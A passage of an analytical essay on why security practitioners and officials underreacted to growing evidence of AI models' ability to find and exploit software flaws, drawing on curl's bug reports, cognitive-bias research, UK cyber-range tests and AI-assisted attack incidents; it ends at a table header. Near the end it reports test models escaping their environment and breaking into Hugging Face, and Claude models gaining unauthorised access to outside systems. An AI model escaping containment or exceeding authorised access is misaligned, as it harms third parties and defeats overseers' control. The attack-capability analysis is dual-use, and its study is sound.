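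The first good report came on 11 August, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. In September an independent researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code scanner. Fort, of AISLE, reported another real vulnerability the same month. Stenberg was surprised, since the curl project already ran half a dozen conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged. The new findings included a memory leak that had been visible in the code for over a decade and places where curl's telnet code violated the old protocol's rules. Stenberg called the tools more evolution than revolution in *A new breed of analyzers* (October 2025), but added that he might be speaking too early.

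Junk reports kept coming. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg reported that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was about to publish. Two of that week's six new reports were AI junk. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards because of the junk, and four days later Anthropic announced the 500 flaws it had found. A practitioner who followed both stories that week would have had trouble judging how good AI had become at finding flaws.

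Junk reports declined in March. On 3 April, four days before Anthropic's announcement, Stenberg wrote in a comment that Willison reproduced: "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good."

| Reports to curl | Number | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards programme, up to January 2024 | 415 | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | 5% |
| ZeroPath and AISLE lists, autumn 2025 | 809 | 15% |
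| From March 2026 | more than one a day by May | 15–16% |

The figure for the autumn lists comes from Stenberg's email of 17 October 2025 and counts any real fault, while the others count only vulnerabilities. The last percentage comes from daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg's April post.

Better models may not be the only reason report quality recovered. curl had just stopped paying for reports, which should deter lazy reporters and raise the average quality whatever tools people use. But it should also have reduced the number of reports, which instead doubled. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same change when Stenberg polled them. Better models were therefore probably the larger cause.

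Anthropic then offered the curl project access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract but never received access. Someone who already had the model eventually ran it on curl's code and sent him the results on 6 May. They listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", which amused him because only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low-severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. In his account, part of a collection of his posts from May 2026, Stenberg concludes that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing", but he also calls AI tools in general significantly better than any traditional analyser.

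The list may have been short because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, leaving less to find. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the scan evidently missed flaws that other people then found. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, including one from March 2001. This was a single scan, though, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD had taken a thousand runs. Stenberg's result is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was far better than its rivals at finding flaws on a small budget. It is almost no evidence about the model's main advance, writing exploits, because nobody asked it to write any for curl.

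### Whether waiting was reasonable

Practitioners who waited through the winter of 2025 had good reasons. Most warnings came from companies that sell AI models or defences against them, and such companies tend to announce breakthroughs whether or not danger is close. Suppose a company would announce one 95% of the time if the danger were close and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an announcement should raise someone's estimate that the danger is close from 10% to just under 12%. Investigating each claim also takes hours that a small team doesn't have, as curl found.

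Even a correct warning might not have deserved priority. Elze, who took Mythos Preview seriously, pointed out that attackers mostly get in through phishing, stolen passwords and flaws the victim already knew about. A manager with a limited budget could sensibly work on those before worrying about zero-days. People who followed Newport's rule, to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent has verified them, would have avoided much wasted effort since 2019.

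But the rule requires people to notice when someone has verified a claim. By October 2025 Stenberg had verified that AI tools could at least find flaws. He was a very good witness, because he had spent nearly two years complaining about AI reports and gained nothing by praising them. His post takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, and anyone can look up the fixes in curl's public code. Three separately built tools, from Google, ZeroPath and AISLE, had found real faults in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who had given AI only a 10% chance of being able to do this should have moved to 75%. The tools may share underlying models, which would make the figure somewhat lower.

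Working demonstrations were another easy way to check reports. *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, recommends that AI tools supply code that triggers each flaw they report. If the flaw isn't real, the code does nothing, and people can see that without reading a long explanation. False alarms rarely come with a working demonstration, just as they rarely came with gunfire like the *Ward*'s. Confirmation from maintainers is stronger evidence still, and Mozilla had confirmed Opus 4.6's Firefox findings in March.

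All these checks concern finding flaws. Before April, a manager could not have learned from events at curl whether a model would soon take over a browser, and the best public evidence on that was still Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits. From roughly October 2025, then, there was good evidence about models' ability to find flaws, but only weak evidence about when exploits would follow. A manager could reasonably wait for better evidence about exploits, but it was less reasonable to dismiss the confirmed flaws along with the junk, because a rising number of real flaws means more patches to install, whoever exploits them.

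### Hindsight bias

People who know what happened find it hard to judge fairly how clear the evidence was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred.

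Students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21% to 38%. Even the outcome that seemed least likely, a stalemate followed by a peace settlement, rose from 12% to 27% among students who read that it had happened. The ending also affected which facts in the account students considered relevant, and so what they counted as signal in Wohlstetter's terms.

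Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so trying to ignore what you know isn't enough to remove the bias.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, the students tried to recall their estimates. About three quarters of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone who says in May 2026 that they saw Mythos coming may be sincere and still be wrong, so a dated, written forecast is much better evidence than their memory.

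Reconstructing this case requires sources from before 7 April, because the meaning of later ones keeps changing. In May, Stenberg wrote that almost nobody found terrible vulnerabilities in curl, and his experience with Mythos Preview seemed to vindicate the sceptics. But on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) called a successful attack extremely difficult in practice, but the curl project rated the flaw high-severity, its first since 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

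By October, the same project seemed to vindicate Anthropic. In November the scanner sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the remaining reports recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Over those months, curl's experience could have supported three different accounts, none of which a practitioner could have known in March.

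The reconstruction also has to include the warnings that failed. Ptacek's post seems prophetic partly because it came out eight days before the announcement. Judging how much attention it deserved when it was published requires knowing how many equally confident posts since GPT-2 had failed. Those posts are hard to find by working backwards from Mythos Preview, because people seldom link to failed forecasts.

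## Steady trends and sudden thresholds

A security manager could have ignored the junk, trusted Stenberg's posts about curl and accepted Mozilla's verdict on Firefox, and still have expected far too little from the next model. Someone can believe that models are improving and still misjudge how far they will get by a given month. People tend to underestimate steady growth and to revise their opinions too little when new evidence arrives. Even someone who avoided both mistakes could have been surprised by the arithmetic of long tasks.

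### Extending a curve by eye

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period, so the amount added keeps getting larger. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue, by intuition, a series of numbers that grew this way. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

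Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give a typical series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. They also summarise a formula that fitted the 1975 answers well. If the true yearly factor is e^b, people behave as if it were

αe^(βb)

An accurate person would have α = 1 and β = 1, but for most participants β was only about 0.2. In this series b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and predicts 403 for 1980. With graphs, β was even lower, at about 0.04, which would give a prediction of 181.

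In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that more data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. Another year of test results might therefore have done little to help a reader who was extending the trend by eye.

Swiss students made the same mistake in March 2020, when the news was full of exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told 227 of them that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days. These are the same rate, and the correct answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600, so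 the first group's median was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer.

Most of these students knew about the problem. In the first group, 83% thought the other participants had guessed too low, as did 91% in the second. An earlier paper on the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, concludes that awareness of the bias does not prevent it.

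The bias can also affect what people are willing to do. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans how many coronavirus cases the country had and that the number was doubling every three days. They asked some participants to guess the total in 15 days' time and others to work up to it in three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and that group also supported social distancing more.

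The bias can explain only part of the surprise at Mythos Preview. A test score can't grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100%, so the bias can't directly explain why the AI Digest respondents underestimated Cybench scores. It better explains why they underestimated AI companies' revenue, which has no such ceiling and was nearly twice the median forecast. People also tend to underestimate quantities like the length of hacking task that models can complete, which has been doubling every few months. But people who follow AI closely often plot such trends on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, or calculate future values. The bias probably matters most for someone who hears that models are "improving fast" and estimates the growth by intuition, though nobody seems to have tested security managers for it.

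How a trend is presented affects how well people estimate it. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students series that shrank instead of growing, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. AI companies could apply this by publishing the cost of a working exploit, which falls as models improve, alongside the scores that rise.

### Revising too little

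The second bias concerns evidence of any kind. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people to consider two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picked a bag by tossing a coin and drew twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Edwards asked how likely it was that they came from the mostly red bag.

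Most people say between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is about 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

Someone who says 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, has changed their estimate by about as much as 1.3 red chips would justify, although the draw was equivalent to four. This underreaction is typical. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should. He thought people understood what each chip meant but were bad at combining the evidence from several.

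If practitioners treated reports about AI as Edwards's participants treated chips, they would have revised their estimates far too little. The security manager's estimate should have risen from 10% to 75% after three independent reports. If she needed three reports to move as far as one should have moved her, it would have risen only to 25%. At 25%, the emergency patching programme would have looked to her like a waste of money, even though she had accepted every report.

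In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people changed their estimates less than the evidence warranted, and that this shortfall was smaller when each piece of evidence was weaker. If the same holds for real news, people would have reacted roughly correctly to a routine product announcement and too little to evidence as strong as Mozilla's confirmation of 22 Firefox vulnerabilities.

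A good objection to all this is that Edwards's "correct" answer assumes the experimenter really does pick the bag by chance and draw fairly. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in belief revision and participant skepticism*, suggest that participants don't fully trust what they learn in an experiment, and that people who doubt a source should revise their beliefs less.

Suppose that a reliable source would warn of a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 9. If there is an even chance that the source is instead tossing a coin, it would warn 70% of the time if the danger were real and 30% if it were not, and the ratio falls to about 2.3. A person who updates by only the smaller ratio has made no mistake, but an experimenter who assumed a ratio of 9 would call them conservative.

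This objection is stronger for practitioners than for students with poker chips. An experimenter has little to gain from a rigged draw, while AI companies have products to sell and had been announcing breakthroughs for years. To show that practitioners were biased rather than sensibly suspicious, someone would have to measure how much they revised their views on evidence from people who gained nothing by it, such as the maintainers of curl and Firefox, and no such measurement exists. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) also reviews conditions in which people revise too much rather than too little. Conservative updating may therefore have contributed to the surprise, but there is little evidence that it did in this case.

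### The arithmetic of long attacks

The third explanation would apply even if nobody were biased. An attack on a company's network has many steps. The attacker finds a way in, steals a password, moves to another machine, and so on. If each step depends on the one before, a single failure can end the attack.

Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and that a model completes each one independently with probability p. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p³². For comparison, the table also gives the chance for a five-step task.

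| Chance of completing each step | Five-step task | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

An increase in a model's success rate per step from 90% to 98% looks unremarkable. It raises the model's chance of completing the short task by half, and its chance of completing the long attack from 3%, which most people would treat as failure, to more than 50%.

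At 90% reliability per step, a model averages about three failures in 32 steps, so it almost never completes the attack. At 98%, it averages fewer than one. If the failure rate starts at 20% and halves every six months, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67% over two years. Someone who watched only completed attacks would see almost nothing for the first six months and then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving at the same rate throughout.

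Real attacks break all of these assumptions. For one thing, some steps are harder than others. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each of 31 steps but only a 5% chance at the remaining one, its overall chance is about 4%. If it then learns the missing skill and its chance at that step rises to 90%, its overall chance rises to about 66%. Writing exploits may have been a skill like this, since Opus 4.6 could already do much of the surrounding work.

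A failed step also doesn't have to end the attack. If a model succeeds in 90% of its tries and gets two independent tries at each step, it completes 99% of the steps, and its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3% to 72% without any new skill. This is one reason software that lets models check their work and try again makes so much difference. On a real network, though, a failed try may alert someone, which makes the second try harder.

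Finally, failures tend to cluster. A model that misreads the network's layout at the start will fail at many later steps for the same reason. If 10% of all steps fail across a hundred runs and the failures are spread at random, about three runs have none. If the same number of failures all fall in twenty runs, the other eighty succeed. The formula therefore predicts the success rate on a particular network poorly, but it does explain how a modest gain in each part can produce a large gain in the whole.

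### What the British institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack in a cyber range called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and must scout it and then take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI also used shorter capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these tasks test individual skills, while the range tests whether a model can combine them.

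On the range, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a few weeks later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten.

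If every step were equally hard and a failure ended the run, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 97.6%. The failure rate per step would have halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%. By the formula, Opus 4.6 should then complete about two runs in ten and Mythos Preview between four and five. They completed none and three. These somewhat lower results could mean that the later steps are harder, or they could be chance, since each model had only ten runs. Either way, the average rose by six steps while the number of complete attacks went from none to three.

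The results also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI let each run use up to 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The jump also came in more than one step. The newer version completed twice as many runs as the earlier one under the same name, so an outsider who tracked only product launches would have missed half of the rise.

The ranges are easier than most real networks. They have no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies normally run, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The first version failed to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got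 stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The newer version completed that range.

### Ability and consequences

Going from 16 steps to 22 is a change in ability. The resulting harm can jump without a jump in ability, or stay flat despite one.

A model that completes 3% of its attacks looks useless on a test of ten runs, but an attacker who uses it against a hundred similar, undefended networks has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. When attackers can try as often as they like, a model becomes dangerous at around 90% reliability per step. Even 98% may not be enough against a bank whose staff notice the first failed attempt and shut the intruder out. Models can therefore become a serious threat to a small clinic months or years before they threaten the bank.

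Thresholds can also be financial. Suppose that criminals can extort $20,000 from a typical small clinic, but breaking in costs them $25,000 in skilled labour, so they leave clinics alone. If AI cuts that cost by 30%, to $17,500, every such clinic becomes worth attacking. The cut might be part of a long, steady decline that alarmed nobody because it had not yet affected clinics.

Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a large jump in ability had no immediate effect on most criminals. Andrew Bailey and the bank chiefs were reacting to consequences that had not yet happened and that depended on how soon attackers would get a comparable model.

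In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip describes a "dangerous threshold effect" in cyber risk from AI. As the risk grew over several years, people could dismiss it as a matter of benchmarks or point out that nobody had seen much real harm. foxphilip argues that this sounds defensible "right until the point when it doesn't". That is a fair description of the problem with waiting for harm, because if harm arrives at a threshold, its absence is weak evidence that the threshold is far away. Its absence is also no evidence that the threshold is close, so a hospital can't use this argument alone to decide whether to spend its money this year or in five years.

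foxphilip makes a further point about the people who called Mythos Preview old news. If earlier models really had similar abilities around December, then an ability that is four months old already counts as old, which says something about the pace. An advance that is merely on trend can still be alarming if the trend is steep.

### Whether the jump was in the model or the scoring

AI researchers had been arguing about sudden jumps in ability since 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was close to zero in the smaller versions and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

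Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how the answers are scored. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right about 8% of the time, and at 95% per digit this rises to 77%. The same arithmetic applies to the 32-step attack. When the researchers instead measured how many changes would turn the model's answer into the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under only two scoring methods, one of which gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

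Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They noted that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look like a jump, but thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because they also saw them on multiple-choice tests.

Later research supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, even with scoring that gives partial credit, models did no better than random guessing until their predictions passed a certain level of accuracy, and then began to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that giving small models extra training on a task makes the jump appear earlier. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict the jump in models trained with up to four times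 as much computing power. So at least some jumps are real features of the models, and at least some of those can be predicted with the right experiment.

The scoring explanation fits The Last Ones well. The average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while complete runs went from none to three in ten. A reader who saw only the second figure would think the change was more abrupt than it was.

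It might also account for much of the ninetyfold rise in Firefox exploits. Suppose a working exploit takes twenty steps (nobody has published the real number). A model that improves from 75% to 94% on each step would complete the exploit about ninety times as often. Its failures per step would fall by about three-quarters, which is a big improvement but much less strange than a ninetyfold one.

But scoring can't explain everything, because Mythos Preview was still far ahead of the other models on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. It was also about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's combined index. At least in writing exploits, Mythos Preview was better than steady progress would have made it.

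It is harder to decide whether to call that emergence. Wei and Schaeffer were arguing about model families whose size and training were known to researchers, and Anthropic has not published those details for Mythos Preview. Companies also release models months apart, so the public sees steady progress inside a laboratory as a series of steps. AISI considered it unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

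The scoring dispute does matter in practice for anyone who was reading test results before April. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 3 Pro completed none of its 13 simulated attacks. If each attack had 32 equally hard steps, a model with 90% reliability per step would score zero out of 13 more often than not. Halving its failure rate should allow it to complete two or three attacks, and halving it again should allow about six. A zero could therefore come from a model that is hopeless at attacks or from one that is two modest improvements away from completing nearly half of them. Readers could tell which only from a count of the steps completed.

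## Why an announcement moved people when the evidence had not

Someone who read the evidence correctly in March and expected a model like Mythos Preview within months would often have needed other people's consent to act on it. A hospital's security manager can't take the booking system offline for a weekend of patching, or hire two engineers, unless her superiors agree. So the third premise of the negligence charge, that the evidence reached the people concerned, has to cover those superiors too. The fifth premise, that people should have acted, depends partly on whether it made sense for her to act alone.

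### Private, shared and common knowledge

Suppose a bank's security chief is the only person there who has read a convincing article about AI and exploits. Her knowledge is private. If she emails the article to each of the five directors separately and it convinces all of them, the knowledge is shared, but each director may still think the other four deleted the email. If she then presents the article at a board meeting and all five say they agree with it, the knowledge becomes common, which means everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

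At the meeting, a director who would have hated to be the only one backing an emergency budget learns that others will back it too, even though the directors learn nothing new about AI.

The security chief has a similar problem. Suppose she puts the chance of a dangerous model by the summer at 60%, and an emergency patching programme would cost $1 million and save $2 million if the model arrives. On average the bank gains $200,000 by starting the programme, but she is safer keeping quiet. If she gets the money and no model arrives, she has wasted $1 million on something no rival bank bothered with. If she says nothing and the model does arrive, every other bank is in the same trouble and nobody singles her out.

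Once an executive's board, regulator and rivals are all openly worried, doing too little becomes riskier for her than doing too much, though she may still think the chance is 60%. Others will now see a wasted million as prudent and an unpatched server as negligence.

This is only an illustration, and there is no good record of how many security chiefs held back such requests before April. But it shows how a security chief could believe the evidence, have the power to ask for money, and still have a sensible reason to wait. That reason doesn't apply to precautions she could take within her existing budget.

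### The smoke-filled room

In the best-known experiment on this kind of waiting, from 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a psychology textbook from the college CNM, after a few minutes they released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Within four minutes the room was so smoky that people had trouble seeing and breathing.

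Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When participants sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. In a third version, each participant sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. One participant in ten reported it, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes, according to the result quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

If three people in a room each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would report it 98% of the time, but the observed rate was 38%. The samples were tiny, but a gap that large is hard to put down to chance.

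There are two common explanations for why people in a group don't react to signs of a fire. They may suspect a fire but not want to look frightened in front of the others, or they may see that the others are calm and conclude that there is no fire. Darley and Latané leaned towards the second. The difference matters for banks, because a security chief who fears embarrassment needs her superiors' backing, while one who was persuaded by her colleagues' calm needs better evidence. In either case the calm can be misleading, since each person may be judging by how the others react.

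### The fire-alarm argument

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) to explain why people were not preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false, yet people who sit through smoke will leave for an alarm. He concludes that an alarm works by creating common knowledge, so nobody loses face by leaving.

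People who said it was too early to work on the dangers of AGI were, he thought, waiting for an alarm of this kind. He gave five reasons why they shouldn't:

1. A distant danger can call for work today. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start planning at once.
2. Inventions look far away until just before they arrive, even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and helped to achieve it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He oversaw one three years later.
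3. The most advanced team determines the date. Everyone else knows less than that team and so tends to guess too late.
4. Researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with their present tools, but the tools improve. Yudkowsky reckoned that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed about five years before.
5. Most confident statements that AGI is far off don't rest on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. There was a silence, and then two tentative answers.

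He argued from these that every sign of AGI would remain open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. In his view, someone could always say the same of the next milestone, so no event would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come.

Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, agrees that the fear of looking frightened slows people down, but she doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when someone in a vest told them to.

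Grace suggests several other ways alarms might work. An alarm may mean that somebody in authority expects you to leave. It gives you a reason to leave that doesn't depend on your own judgement, so nobody can call you a coward for acting on it. It may wake you up, or be too loud to sit through. None of these requires common knowledge, and most vary in degree.

She also points to dangers that people tackled without any alarm. Small groups of scientists were the first to worry about the ozone layer, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences then led to bans on the chemicals damaging it. She sees this as the normal process, in which evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others gradually join them.

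One commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of Grace's essay on the website LessWrong, accepted that alarms are rare but thought their rarity was the problem. The commenter argued that creating common knowledge takes effort, and that for most dangers nobody has built the means to do it. Grace makes the related point that people install fire alarms and could install something similar for AI.

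### Whether April was a fire alarm

The two weeks before the announcement offer a rough test of whether the evidence alone would move people. *Fortune* reported the leak on 26 March, and Axios reported the private warnings to officials three days later, but there is no public record of an urgent meeting of bank chiefs after either report. The Treasury Secretary held one on 7 April, the day of the announcement.

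The announcement contained much better evidence than the leak, including that the model had written 181 browser exploits, and this explains some of the reaction. But the announcement also made the danger common knowledge. After 26 March, a bank chief who had read about the model in *Fortune* could not assume that her regulator had too, but by the second week of April she could assume that everyone she dealt with had heard about Mythos Preview and knew that she had as well.

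In other ways the announcement was a poor alarm. Everyone knows that a fire alarm means leaving the building, but there was no agreed response to Mythos Preview. Most of the early action was meetings, and the British authorities' joint statement in May set no new expectations. Security experts also continued to disagree about whether the danger was real.

The events of April don't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace, because Yudkowsky was writing about AGI and Mythos Preview is not AGI. But each account fits some of the people involved well. Vulnerability researchers had been changing their methods for months as evidence came in, which is the gradual process Grace expects. Bank chiefs and ministers acted within days of each other, which is closer to the response to an alarm that Yudkowsky describes.

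Officials also have a weaker excuse for waiting than a security chief does, because a Treasury Secretary can create common knowledge among bankers at any time by summoning them. If Anthropic had already briefed him or his colleagues in March, they did not need to wait for the public to find out, unless the company had asked them to keep it confidential.

### Events that drew less response

To find out what was special about the announcement, it helps to look at other events that could have caused as much alarm.

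On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025). The company had caught a group of hackers, now known as GTG-1002, using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

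Smith (2025) reported the story in *Fortune* the next day, and it made front pages elsewhere. But according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Digital Spirits, the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

Many practitioners did not believe Anthropic. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt" and relays Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic published none of the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

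The attacks on Mexican agencies did far more damage. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single capable operator who directed every stage, while *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says AI did around 75% of the work.

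Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, later found that the campaign had also reached a large water utility. Claude identified the utility's control systems as a valuable target without being asked, although the attackers had not set out to interfere with its physical equipment. The attempt to get into those systems failed.

The Israeli startup Gambit Security discovered the campaign, and Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported Gambit's first findings on 25 February. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quoted Gambit's researchers as saying the attacks should "serve as a wake-up call". Gambit held back its full report to give the victims time to respond. The report came out on 10 April, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report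 says*. That was three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a very bad time to seek attention for a different story about Claude.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave the name JadePuffer to a criminal who used an AI agent for extortion in late June 2026. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent stole passwords, moved between machines, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note. When one step failed, it was running a corrected version 31 seconds later. But a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and probably obtained one of the passwords beforehand.

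Practitioners took this calmly. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) notes that the criminal had not kept the keys to unlock the data or given an address for payment, so the extortion was unlikely to earn anything. Sysdig thought the important point was how little skill such an attack now takes. The attack is arguably more worrying because the criminal who got this far was incompetent.

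### The disclosures of July 2026

The response was very different three weeks after Sysdig's report, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just launched, and a stronger, unreleased model.

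Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI to explain an incident the company called "unprecedented". On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

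In the week before OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had reported that an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack. The report caused a stir among security specialists, but politicians sent letters only after OpenAI said that the agent was its own. The event was the same, but there was now a well-known American company to hold responsible.

### Testing the explanations

The announcement may have moved people because of who made it, because withholding a product was costly, because the examples were vivid, or because officials called everyone together. The table compares the five events.

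| Event | Who reported it | Costly for the speaker | Known harm to outsiders | Official response |
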